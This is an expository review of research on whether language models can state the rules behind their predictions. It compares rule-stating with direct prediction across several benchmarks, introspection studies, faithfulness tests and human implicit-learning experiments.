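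Li and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that predicting was easier than stating the rule. In each of 100 problems, they changed one of the three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50 to 13 per cent on stated rules and from 66 to 15 per cent on predictions. Claude's fell from 37 to 7 per cent on rules and from 65 to 22 per cent on predictions. They concluded that predicting was no easier than stating the rule, because both scores fell by roughly similar proportions.

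The control shows that the models weren't guessing blindly, although blind guesses at three numbers were unlikely to succeed often anyway. It is much weaker evidence that the tasks are equally hard, because a model with a partly right rule also needs sound examples, and its predictions would get worse without them. Claude also lost a smaller share of its correct predictions (66 per cent) than of its correct rules (81 per cent).

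The size of the gap depends heavily on how the tester asks. The main prompts required the answer alone, in a fixed format. In a further experiment on three-element lists, GPT-4o stated 46 per cent of the rules and predicted 76 per cent of the outputs. Starting the prompt with five solved problems raised the share of rules it stated to 63 per cent and left its predictions at 76, which closed more than half of the gap. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, without solved problems, narrowed the gap further, to 7 points, but mostly because its predictions fell to 57 per cent.

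The gap can reverse. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 8,000 problems in one format at a time and tested it on 100 new ones. In each format it had trained on, the model stated rules more accurately than it predicted outputs. For lists, its accuracy was 89 per cent on rules and 82 per cent on predictions. For strings, it was 50 per cent on rules and 35 per cent on predictions.

### Help from nearby examples

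If a model doesn't use a general rule, it may be working from whichever example most resembles the test input. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are at distance 1. On five-element lists, GPT-4o predicted 66 per cent of outputs correctly from five random examples, 84 per cent when every example was within distance 1 of the test list, and 49 per cent when every number in every example differed from its counterpart in the test list by more than 1. Accuracy ranked the same way for GPT-4o in the other formats, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five-element lists, with 68, 90 and 60 per cent.

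A model can predict a test case correctly from a similar example without knowing the function. If it has seen that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7] under the rule above, it could copy that output for [4, 4, 7] and be right, because the first number has no effect. Copying fails for [3, 5, 7], which becomes [12, 12, 7]. But a model could still get this right if it noticed that raising the second number by 1 raises the first two outputs by 1, without working out that the function adds two elements.

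When GPT-4o solved a test list with the help of near examples, what it had learned applied mainly to similar lists. It could be right on over 90 per cent of other lists within distance 1 of the solved one, but its accuracy fell for lists further away, to around 50 per cent over all possible lists in one setting.

However, near examples can't explain most of Claude's 79 per cent, because random draws seldom produce them. Two random digits differ by at most 1 with probability 0.28, so a random three-element example has a 0.28³ chance, or about 2 per cent, of being within 1 of the test list in every position. With five examples, only about one problem in ten includes one that close. For eight-element lists the figure is about one in 5,300, which may be part of the reason that predictions lost their lead on some of the longer lists. About two-thirds of the three-element problems have an example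 within 3 of the test list in every position, but an example that is off by 3 throughout helps much less.

In the experiment, GPT-4o was still right about half the time when it had no near examples. Li and colleagues then took problems that models had solved from distant examples only and asked the models to write a rule and apply it. GPT-4o and Claude were right on 74 per cent of these, so they may well have been using rules when they had no close example to copy.

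Models can also predict without a rule by relying on defaults. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* reports that when testers stop models from recognising a human language, the models fall back on whatever most languages do, which is the right answer for most languages.

### Forty-eight concepts with enough evidence

Li and colleagues didn't check that their examples ruled out every rule but one. Liu, Wan and Liu did check this in *Beyond Prediction* (October 2026). They also removed the unfairness in scoring by grading the stated rule on the same predictions.

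Each of their inputs describes an item by seven or eight attributes, each of them low, medium or high. The output is HELP or HURT. A concept puts conditions on up to three or four of the attributes, and the other four never matter. Under AND, an item helps if it meets every condition. Under OR, one condition is enough. Under the third form, m-of-K, the item has to meet at least m of the K conditions, which here means two out of three or three out of four. One AND concept is

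x1 is medium or high, AND x5 is low or medium.

There were 48 concepts, 16 of each form. The prompt stated which form to expect and included 100 or 200 labelled examples, half HELP and half HURT. Liu and colleagues listed every concept the model might consider and confirmed that 100 examples were enough to rule out all but one for 47 of the 48 concepts. With 200 examples, this was true for all 48, so a failure to find the concept was almost never due to too few examples.

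Liu and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model predicted outputs directly for held-out inputs and, in a separate prompt, stated the concept as a list of attributes with their allowed levels. The researchers then executed the stated concept on the same inputs. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the table gives the range across the four models.

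| Form | Direct prediction | Stated concept | Attributes listed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 |
| OR | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 |
| m-of-K | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 |

Direct prediction scored higher than the stated rule for every model on every form. Unequal scoring can't account for this gap, because a rule that is wrong in one detail still earns credit here for every input it gets right.

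A case-by-case comparison fills in the two cells where the answers disagree. In this table, "right" refers to the output for one held-out input.

| Model | Only the direct prediction right | Only the stated concept right | Correct predictions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 18 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 33 | 32% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86 | 34 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 90 | 22 | 39% |

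If the two methods were equally good, disagreements would split about evenly, and the probability of a split as lopsided as Qwen's 84 to 18 would be about two in 100 billion. That figure treats the inputs as independent, which they aren't, because one bad concept causes errors on many inputs. The difference is still large and goes the same way for all four models. A stated concept that gave random answers would contradict half of the correct predictions, so these concepts were only slightly better than chance.

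The enumeration also weakens an argument from *MIRAGE*. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples and found that models usually needed fewer to predict a test output correctly than to state the rule. They took this as a sign that the predictions didn't rest on a rule. But it takes fewer examples to determine one output than a whole function, so a perfect reasoner would also predict the output before it could state the rule. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the median number of examples needed to determine one held-out answer was between 7 and 21, depending on the form and the test, compared with between 14 and 52 for the whole concept.

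### What the models got wrong in their concepts

For each concept, Liu and colleagues separately scored whether the model listed exactly the relevant attributes, gave the right levels for the relevant attributes it listed, and found m. They also checked whether the whole concept behaved the same as the true one on all inputs, or on a sample of up to 4,096 when there were too many.

No model ever listed exactly the right attributes. The models listed nearly every attribute, although the prompt said to include only features that matter. For correctly listed attributes, they gave the right levels 38 to 71 per cent of the time under AND but 5 to 24 per cent under OR, where they usually erred by allowing too many. They gave the right value of m at most 3 per cent of the time, and three of the four models always set it too high when they were wrong.

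Adding extra conditions to an otherwise correct rule is enough to produce scores like those in the first table. Suppose a model states both true conditions of the AND concept above, which has seven attributes, but adds a condition on each of the other five, each allowing two of the three levels. An item that should help meets all five extra conditions with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent, so the stated concept rejects the other 87 per cent. It still gets every HURT item right, so it scores about 57 per cent on a balanced test. Under OR, extra conditions make the stated concept accept almost everything. With three true conditions and four extra ones, a HURT item meets none of the extra ones with probability (1/3)⁴, or about 1 per cent, for a score of 51 per cent.

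A model can therefore score very low on the stated concept and still know a good deal about which attributes matter. Listing extra attributes does not always make the stated concept wrong. Qwen stated an equivalent concept in 6 per cent of the AND tests despite never listing the right set of attributes, presumably because it allowed all three levels of each extra attribute and so excluded nothing.

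The prompts may have encouraged the habit. They presented the task as updating a "current rule", which was empty, with instructions to change it as little as possible and output nothing else. Liu and colleagues also tried letting the models reason first and having them criticise and correct their own concepts, but neither helped reliably. Qwen's score on AND fell from 63 to 54 per cent when it reasoned first. However, the prompt asked for only a few sentences of reasoning, which is very little for sorting through 200 examples.

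The models had less trouble applying a concept. Given the true concept in plain language, they predicted 76 to 100 per cent of outputs correctly. Notation also mattered here. Mistral applied OR concepts with 93 per cent accuracy when they were written in plain language, but with 64 per cent accuracy when they were written as a list of levels, which is lower than its accuracy when predicting directly from examples.

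Liu and colleagues found a similar gap on two older datasets. On MONK-1, a standard artificial concept, the models scored 65 to 81 per cent when they classified cases directly and 48 to 52 per cent when their stated concepts were applied to the cases. The answer format may explain some of that gap, because part of MONK-1's rule is that two attributes have the same value, and the format, a list of allowed values for each attribute, can't express this. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, Qwen scored 96 per cent directly and 67 per cent through its stated concept.

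### Hints and decoys

Liu and colleagues put parts of the true concept into the prompt to find out which missing information limited the models. Telling the models how many attributes were relevant hardly helped. For AND concepts, naming the relevant attributes raised the share of fully correct concepts from almost zero to between 19 and 84 per cent, depending on the model. For OR and m-of-K concepts, the same hint left the share at zero.

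Attributes and levels together brought the figure to 81 per cent or more for every model under AND and OR. For those forms the attributes and levels are the whole concept, so the model only has to copy them out, which makes the result less impressive. With m-of-K, where m was still missing, results ranged from zero for Gemma to 100 per cent for Mistral.

In the decoy test, Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct attributes but added one wrong level to each condition. The models still had the examples, which contradicted the hint, so they could have corrected it by checking. Under AND, Qwen corrected it 97 per cent of the time and Gemma 31 per cent. Under OR, no model exceeded 38 per cent, and under m-of-K none exceeded 16 per cent. Most of the time, the models seem to have relied on the hint without testing it properly against the data.

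### Training a model to state its concepts

Liu and colleagues next trained two versions of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 m-of-K concepts. One version learned only to state the concept, while the other learned to state it and predict outputs. They tested both on 570 new concepts with combinations of attributes that hadn't appeared in training.

| Training | Direct prediction | Concept fully correct |
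|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating and predicting | 98% | 97% |

After joint training, the model scored at least 94 per cent on both skills when tested on AND and OR concepts, which it had not trained on. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore infer these concepts from examples and state them, so the larger models did not fail because they were too small.

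The strangest result in the study is in the middle row, where the model stated the concept correctly almost every time but predicted no better than chance. The prompt contained all the information it needed, but training only on written concepts may have impaired its ability to give the single-word answers the predictions required. A tester who looked only at predictions would have concluded that the model had learned nothing.

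The experiment can't show whether learning to state concepts improves prediction. Joint training used three times as many training items, two-thirds of them predictions, and no version was trained on predictions alone.

### Acting on a rule in HERO'S JOURNEY

In June 2026, Zheng, Misra and colleagues released HERO'S JOURNEY, a text adventure in which a player has to act on a hidden rule. The player reads accounts of earlier quests, which contain enough information to recover the rule, and then has to defeat a new guardian. In four of the eight tasks, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon works. In the other four, they determine an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

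Since a wrong weapon only costs time, a player can win by trying everything. The task score therefore multiplies the success rate by an efficiency score. If brute force would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

The score is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. With five possible weapons, success on the third attempt scores about 0.17. The paper's worked example gives 0.42, which doesn't follow from its formula.

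For the rule score, the player describes the rule in words, and a judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, compares the description with a reference and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Two people independently scored 99 of the descriptions. Their agreement with each other was 0.795 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and penalizes two-point differences more than one-point differences. Their agreement with the judge was 0.84 and 0.79. By that measure the judge was as reliable as a person, but the sample had 33 descriptions at each score, while most descriptions in the full set scored 0. The judge was also one of the models being tested, though it gave its own descriptions low scores.

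These are averages over the eight tasks, calculated from the published figures, with the rule score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Player | Task score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.71 |

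The two scores use different scales, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure how much predictions and stated rules disagree. But players who did better at the tasks also tended to be better at stating the rules. Across the 48 pairings of a model with a task, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54, where 1 means that both scores put the pairings in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 for the weapon tasks and 0.36 for the extra-step tasks, though the 0.36 could be due to chance. For people it was 0.85, but there were only seven of them, and they played just one version of each task.

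A correlation between average scores for stated rules and predictions doesn't show how often a model gets one right and the other wrong in the same game. A model could state the correct rule in half its games and predict the test cases correctly only in the other half, and both averages would be 50%.

On some tasks, a model's task score and rule score are far apart. On a task where one special role overrides the usual choice of weapon, Gemini had a task score of 0.60 and a rule score of zero. On a task where class decides the extra step and role decides its timing, GPT-OSS-120B had a task score of 0.03 and a rule score of 0.42. Much of the failure in cases like the second may come from difficulty carrying out the steps. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.4-mini which extra steps a guardian required, its accuracy was 27 points higher than its task score.

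To look for signs of copying, the researchers changed how many accounts the player could read. On several tasks, scores rose until the accounts were just sufficient to identify the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the player was working out the rule. On one weapon task, scores instead peaked while the accounts were still incomplete and then fell, closely following the success rate of a player who picks at random from the weapons in the accounts. Such a player is right more often when there are few accounts, because there are fewer weapons to pick from. No model scored above 0.20 for stating that task's rule.

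All the models had to answer in a fixed format with at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words). People had no comparable limit on their thinking, so their lead over the models in stating rules is hard to interpret.

### A study where rules and answers improved together

In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues reported a much closer match between stated rules and answers. In their puzzles, the model sees a few images with questions and answers that follow a hidden rule, such as "count the red objects", and has to answer a question about a new image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, to work out the rule in writing before answering. They then compared four models on two sets of puzzles and found that those with more accurate rules also gave more correct answers.

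The difference from the earlier studies comes largely from what the judge read. In *MIRAGE* and *Beyond Prediction*, the model stated the rule in one prompt and predicted in another, so the two could disagree. Here the judge read the reasoning that led to the answer and decided whether it followed the true rule. Sound reasoning usually leads to a correct answer. Training also strengthened the link between reasoning and answer, because Li and colleagues kept only examples of reasoning that matched the rule and reached the correct answer.

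Four models are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that better rules lead directly to better answers, and its other results suggest that rules account for only part of the improvement. The untrained model averaged 50 per cent over all the puzzles when it answered directly. Training it on answers alone, with no written rules, raised the average to 60 per cent, and the full method reached 72. On two of the eight kinds of puzzle, training on answers alone beat the full method.

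Writing out reasoning can also make a model less accurate. On the larger set of puzzles, the untrained model was right about 60 per cent of the time when it answered directly but only 20 per cent when the prompt told it to think first. Explicitly telling it to infer the rule and apply it raised the score to 40 per cent. *Think Through a Bottleneck* reports a similar effect on language puzzles, where models often did worse when they wrote and refined a rule than when they simply answered. Predictions made through a written rule can therefore badly understate what a weak model can do.

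### Stronger models and better prompts

None of these four studies tested the models that lead the ARC leaderboards in late 2026, so the size of the gap between those models' predictions and their stated rules is unknown. Tests of other recent models suggest that the gap could be much smaller on tasks that suit them. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (July 2026), four leading models wrote logical theories that a program then used to answer questions about scenes. Three of them scored 100 per cent on questions about simple shapes and 93 to 95 per cent on a harder set about moving objects. Smaller models often failed to write a theory that the program could use. Of the 19 theories that Qwen3.5-9B completed, 12 contained errors that stopped the program from reading them.

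A strong model may also have worked out more than its stated rules show. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had leading models infer the laws of invented worlds, such as one where force equals mass times velocity. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked for the smallest possible set of rules, with cross-references between them, doubled the share of well-organised answers in that world and raised it to 15 out of 15 in a world built on Aristotle's physics. However, a sound grasp of a rule didn't guarantee the right numbers. None of the models' 45 numerical predictions in the force world went in the wrong direction. In a world where things decay, the models again nearly always got the direction right but couldn't reliably calculate the amounts.

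Experienced markers still find fault with how leading models state rules. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) had jurors from the International Linguistics Olympiad mark five AI systems' solutions to puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The systems often gave an example where the marking scheme required a rule. For instance, when asked how a language marks tense, a system might quote one past and one future verb without naming the suffixes, and receive no marks. The jurors also saw systems miss broad patterns that human contestants sometimes found. A system that quotes the right verb forms may well be able to produce more of them, so it probably loses some marks only because of how it presents its answer. Missing a broad pattern is more serious because it will eventually lead to wrong predictions too.

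## Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model can predict every output correctly and state the right rule without having used that rule to make its predictions. Suppose a model has seen the results of the seven queries that identified the threshold function, which gives 1 above 58. It predicts each new output by copying the output of the nearest queried number. Every number up to 58 is nearest to an example that gave 0, and every number from 59 upwards is nearest to one that gave 1, so copying gets all 100 outputs right. If the tester then asks for the rule, the model can work out "greater than 58" from the same seven examples. That statement is correct but not faithful, because it doesn't describe the process that produced the predictions.

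With those seven examples, copying and the threshold rule give the same answer for every input, so extra test inputs won't distinguish them. The tester can distinguish them by changing the examples, for instance by adding a false one, f(83) = 0. A model that copies will then answer 0 for 90, while a model that keeps to "greater than 58" will answer 1.

### Rules that come after the answer

A model may also answer first and then compose a rule to fit the answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tests for this in models that accept images. Each model states how much of an apple must be red before it would call the apple red, and also judges pictures of apples. Claude Opus 4.6 often estimated the red area and then gave an answer that contradicted its own rule. When asked for the colour first and the rule second, one model came up with a threshold of 75 per cent and justified it as an industry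 standard. The stated rules also depended heavily on the version of the prompt.

If a model followed its stated rule but slightly misjudged areas, its answers would contradict the rule mostly near the threshold. In this study the contradictions were most common elsewhere, so errors in measuring the red area probably don't explain all of them. People did follow the rules they stated, according to the paper.

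### Rules that a model uses but can't state

A model can also follow a rule but fail to state it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to sort strings of five words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The training included altered strings meant to expose near-misses, such as "parisian" for "paris" or "fro g" for "frog". On ten kinds of rule, the model correctly sorted over 90 per cent of both ordinary and altered strings, but it failed all 200 times it was asked to state the rule in its own words. For each kind of rule, the researchers then trained the model on written explanations of the other nine before asking again. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and exceeded 15 per cent on only one.

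It is tempting to conclude that GPT-3 had learned ten rules and couldn't put them into words, but I would not go that far

 on this evidence. When Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of the training, accuracy on that kind stayed above 90 per cent for all ten rules in one case, but for only six and three rules in two others. On unfamiliar strings, then, the model wasn't always following the intended rule. Training it to give one-word labels may also have damaged its ability to write anything else, much as training on written concepts alone left Qwen2.5-7B unable to predict.

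GPT-4 did far better without fine-tuning. With labelled strings in its prompt, it classified 93 per cent of altered strings correctly on its three best rules and stated the rule 72 per cent of the time. But the examples were also in its prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have inferred the rule separately from classifying the strings. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't exclude this. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. By that definition, "greater than 58" could count as a faithful explanation from the model that copies its nearest example.

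### Functions learned in training

A tester can prevent that kind of separate inference by leaving the examples out of the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python files about 19 functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2. Each function had a meaningless name like "rkadzu", and the files gave its outputs for particular inputs but never its definition. The model then had to say what each function computed, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning.

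The model could define most of the simple functions, but it did worse on those that both multiply and add. It could also invert functions, finding x from f(x), although its training examples only ran them forwards. To check that the model wasn't just giving certain formulas whatever the function's name, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about the other names. A model that always picked one of the 19 definitions regardless of the name would be right about 5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, models could define functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are unlikely to have appeared often in their earlier training data.

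Models that predicted outputs well didn't always define the function well. In a version without function names, each model trained on a mixture of two functions drawn from a set of five. The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly but were poor at picking the two functions from a list, though better than chance.

A reader asked whether the model's wrong predictions matched its wrong definitions. In response, one author compared the accuracy of predictions outside the training range with the accuracy of definitions for each fine-tuned model and function. The correlation was about 0.16, so either score accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other, though a correlation can be low because one of the scores hardly varies. The author also examined one model fine-tuned on 1.75x. It got 82 per cent of the outputs right outside the training range, but its definitions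 included 2x, 3.5x, 1.5x and 15.72x. Its predictions agreed much better with the true function than with these definitions, so the definitions can't have produced the predictions. This check covered only one model and one function, but it is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn a function's outputs and its definition somewhat independently.

### Models that describe their own training

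Later experiments found a closer link between what models do and what they report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices to infer them from. They also couldn't have guessed the weights from general knowledge, because the weights were random.

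*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes related work by Betley and colleagues, in which models that had learned to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. It also cites Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. Hidden-function tests could use a similar comparison by asking a second model to state the rule from the same examples. If the second model can do so equally well, a correct statement is no evidence that the first model knows how it made its predictions.

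Training might still store a behaviour and its description separately. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes that less likely for simple behaviours. It found that a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest add-ons that can change a network's behaviour, is enough to make a model describe what it has learned, and such a small add-on has little room to store the two separately. However, the internal representations differed between kinds of behaviour, which counts against a general ability to introspect. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls these spontaneous self-reports unreliable and trains models to give better ones, but leaves open whether the improved reports come from introspection.

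### Inputs that separate the rivals

The easiest test of faithfulness is to check whether a model's predictions match its stated rule. They did in over 90 per cent of the ConceptARC answers that Beger and colleagues examined. How strongly a match suggests that the model used the stated rule depends on the inputs tested. If a model states "at least 58" but actually uses "greater than 58", only the input 58 can reveal the difference.

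The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(predictions | the model uses the stated rule) / P(predictions | it uses a rival rule).

An input on which both rules give the same output multiplies this ratio by 1, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose the model makes an error on 5 per cent of inputs whichever rule it uses. Where the rules differ on a yes-or-no output, a prediction that matches the stated rule multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the errors are independent and the rules differ on only 2 of 100 inputs, matching the stated rule on all 100 multiplies the ratio by 19², or 361.

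Wrong statements are especially useful for testing whether a model used the rule it stated. If a model wrongly states the rule as "at least 58" and predicts 1 for the input 58, its statement and prediction contain the same mistake, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated.

The tester still has to think of the rival rules. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with perfect scores on "contains the word 'lizard'" might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is an invented word that no tester would try. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a grue-like problem about people. A person's past sums might fit both ordinary addition and "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below some limit and gives 5 otherwise.

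A mismatch isn't conclusive either, because a model may try to follow its rule and fail. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Some prompts told the model to assume that the statement was true, scan the list from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. This procedure helped with short and medium-length lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew.

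### Working back from errors

Far fewer processes lead to a particular wrong answer than to the right one. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used this to look for the rules behind mistakes on ARC. They start with a correct program for a task and a wrong grid from a person or a model. A language model proposes small edits to the program, and they run each edited version and keep those that reproduce the wrong grid exactly.

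This worked for 49 per cent of the human errors in their study, 52 per cent of the errors by Qwen3.5-27B, and between 54 and 63 per cent of those by GPT-OSS-120B, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In one task, the solver had to recolour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that chose the rightmost shape instead. That program fits the first two examples but not the third, so people who gave this answer may have settled on a rule before checking it against all the examples.

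About a fifth of the human errors that the method could reproduce came from programs like this, which fit only some of the examples. Another 1.7 per cent came from programs that fit every example, so the people who gave those answers may have found an unintended rule and applied it correctly.

The method recovers possible rules, with a median of two programs for each human error. The language model also sees the wrong grid before it proposes any edits, which makes it easier to find a program that produces the grid in a different way from the solver. LeGris and colleagues say that their programs don't describe how anyone arrived at a rule. A tester who has the solver's stated rule can learn more by applying it to the same input. If it produces the same wrong grid, that is good evidence that the solver used it.

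### The law behind the predictions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to recover the law implied by a model's predictions. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Newton's law explains these orbits with a force

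F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force and then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions.

Doing this for five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search itself was sound, because it recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

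These formulas describe how the model performed a new task that Vafa and colleagues had trained it on, not how it predicted orbits. The result does show that the model hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could readily reuse. It could predict orbits without that law because planets follow ellipses, which Johannes Kepler described before anyone had a theory of gravity. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, which was all that its original training had required.

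Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that those ten values were forces. Most of their predictions of the values at the other times were poor. All three could presumably recite Newton's law, so knowing a rule in words didn't ensure that they recognised where it applied.

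The way the model received the positions may have caused much of the trouble. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the model more stable. The model then fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long record of past positions, but developed internal representations of force when it had only the most recent ones.

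The reason that recent positions are enough lies in Newton's mechanics. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position p follows approximately

next p = 2 × current p − previous p + acceleration × (Δt)²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A model that sees just two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, but it can use this equation. So two models can both predict orbits well, and "I calculate the force of gravity" might be a faithful statement from one and not from the other.

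### Changing the model's internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test directly whether its reports and its decisions come from the same source. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a prompt gives an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. The researchers search for a small part of the model's internal activity that controls one of its answers. They then replace it with the corresponding activity from a different prompt and see which answers change.

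| Part replaced | Qwen2.5-3B: colour changes | Qwen2.5-3B: recipient changes | Falcon3-3B: colour changes | Falcon3-3B: recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part found by targeting the colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Part found by targeting the recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen, the researchers could change the colour that the model reported without ever changing who received the object. The colour it reported and the colour it used in applying the rule were therefore at least partly separate. The separation was less clean in Falcon. Both models are small, and the Qwen figures come from single runs. A search like this can also find a part of the model that can control an answer but normally doesn't. Steele and colleagues reduce that risk by allowing only simple, linear parts.

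The prompt in this task supplied the rule, but the method would also work when the function is hidden. A researcher could look for a change to a model's internals that moves its stated threshold from 58 to 70, then ask for f(65). If the prediction also switches from 1 to 0, the statement and the prediction probably share a source. If the prediction stays at 1, the model is using something other than the threshold it states.

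### What people can say about what they have learned

Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1960s. Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters could come next. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed them. People did better than chance, although they could say little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

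Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found a similar split in 1984 with a simulated sugar factory. Participants chose the size of the workforce each turn and tried to keep production at a target. Leaving out the units, the hidden function was

output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a small random number.

If the target output is 9 and the last output was 5, the right workforce is 7, because 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but not at answering written questions about it. Instruction by itself improved their answers but not their control.

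David Shanks and Mark St John objected in 1994 that many such experiments compare unequal tests. They argued that a verbal test has to be as sensitive as the performance test and has to ask about the information people used. Someone in Reber's experiment might notice that certain pairs of letters come up often. That is enough to sort strings better than chance, but when asked for "the rules", they may not think these pairs are worth mentioning.

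The same objection applies to GPT-3's score of zero. Sherburn and colleagues compared a long series of yes-or-no classifications with an open question that allowed no partial credit. When they let the fine-tuned model choose between two rules, it beat chance on about half of the ten rules. A tester can make the comparison fairer by scoring the stated rule on the same inputs as the predictions, as the *Beyond Prediction* study did. It also makes sense to ask a model how it reached an answer, since a model that copies its nearest example has no general rule to report.

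In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. A highlight showed which stretch of the line the AI was using, and the class depended on whether that stretch contained a peak or a valley. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

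The highlighting was fully accurate for 51 of the participants, and 23 of those 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Only 12 of the 23 stated the right rule, while nine stated a wrong one and two gave none. Luck can't account for the other 11, because guessing gives only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting 16 or more right. Of the 14 people who stated the right rule, 12 predicted accurately, so in this task a correct statement was a much better sign of accurate prediction than accurate prediction was of a correct statement.

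By Shanks and St John's standard, one open question is a weak test of what those 11 people knew. Short answers are also hard to mark, and the two markers initially disagreed on 13.5 per cent of them. Baer and colleagues suggest that some participants may have learned to use the highlighting without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule, while others may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

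### What counts as understanding

Whether the 11 understood the rule depends on what understanding requires. They did if it requires only successful prediction, but not if it requires an explicit rule. If it requires the right internal process, the answer depends on how each of them reached their predictions. A lookup table is a useful second case because it predicts perfectly without any process that resembles reasoning.

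| Requirement | Table of all 100 threshold outputs | Accurate predictor who can't state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prediction | Understands | Understands |
| An explicit rule | Doesn't, unless someone adds the rule to the table | Doesn't |
| The right internal process | Doesn't | Depends on the process |

Few people would accept that the table understands anything. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Someone who thinks prediction is enough can answer that such tables are impossible for most functions. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters, too many to store, so a model that predicts well on random ones must be using something more compact. This is a good practical reason to trust predictions when there are too many possible inputs to store, but it doesn't apply to the threshold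 function, which needs a table of only 100 entries.

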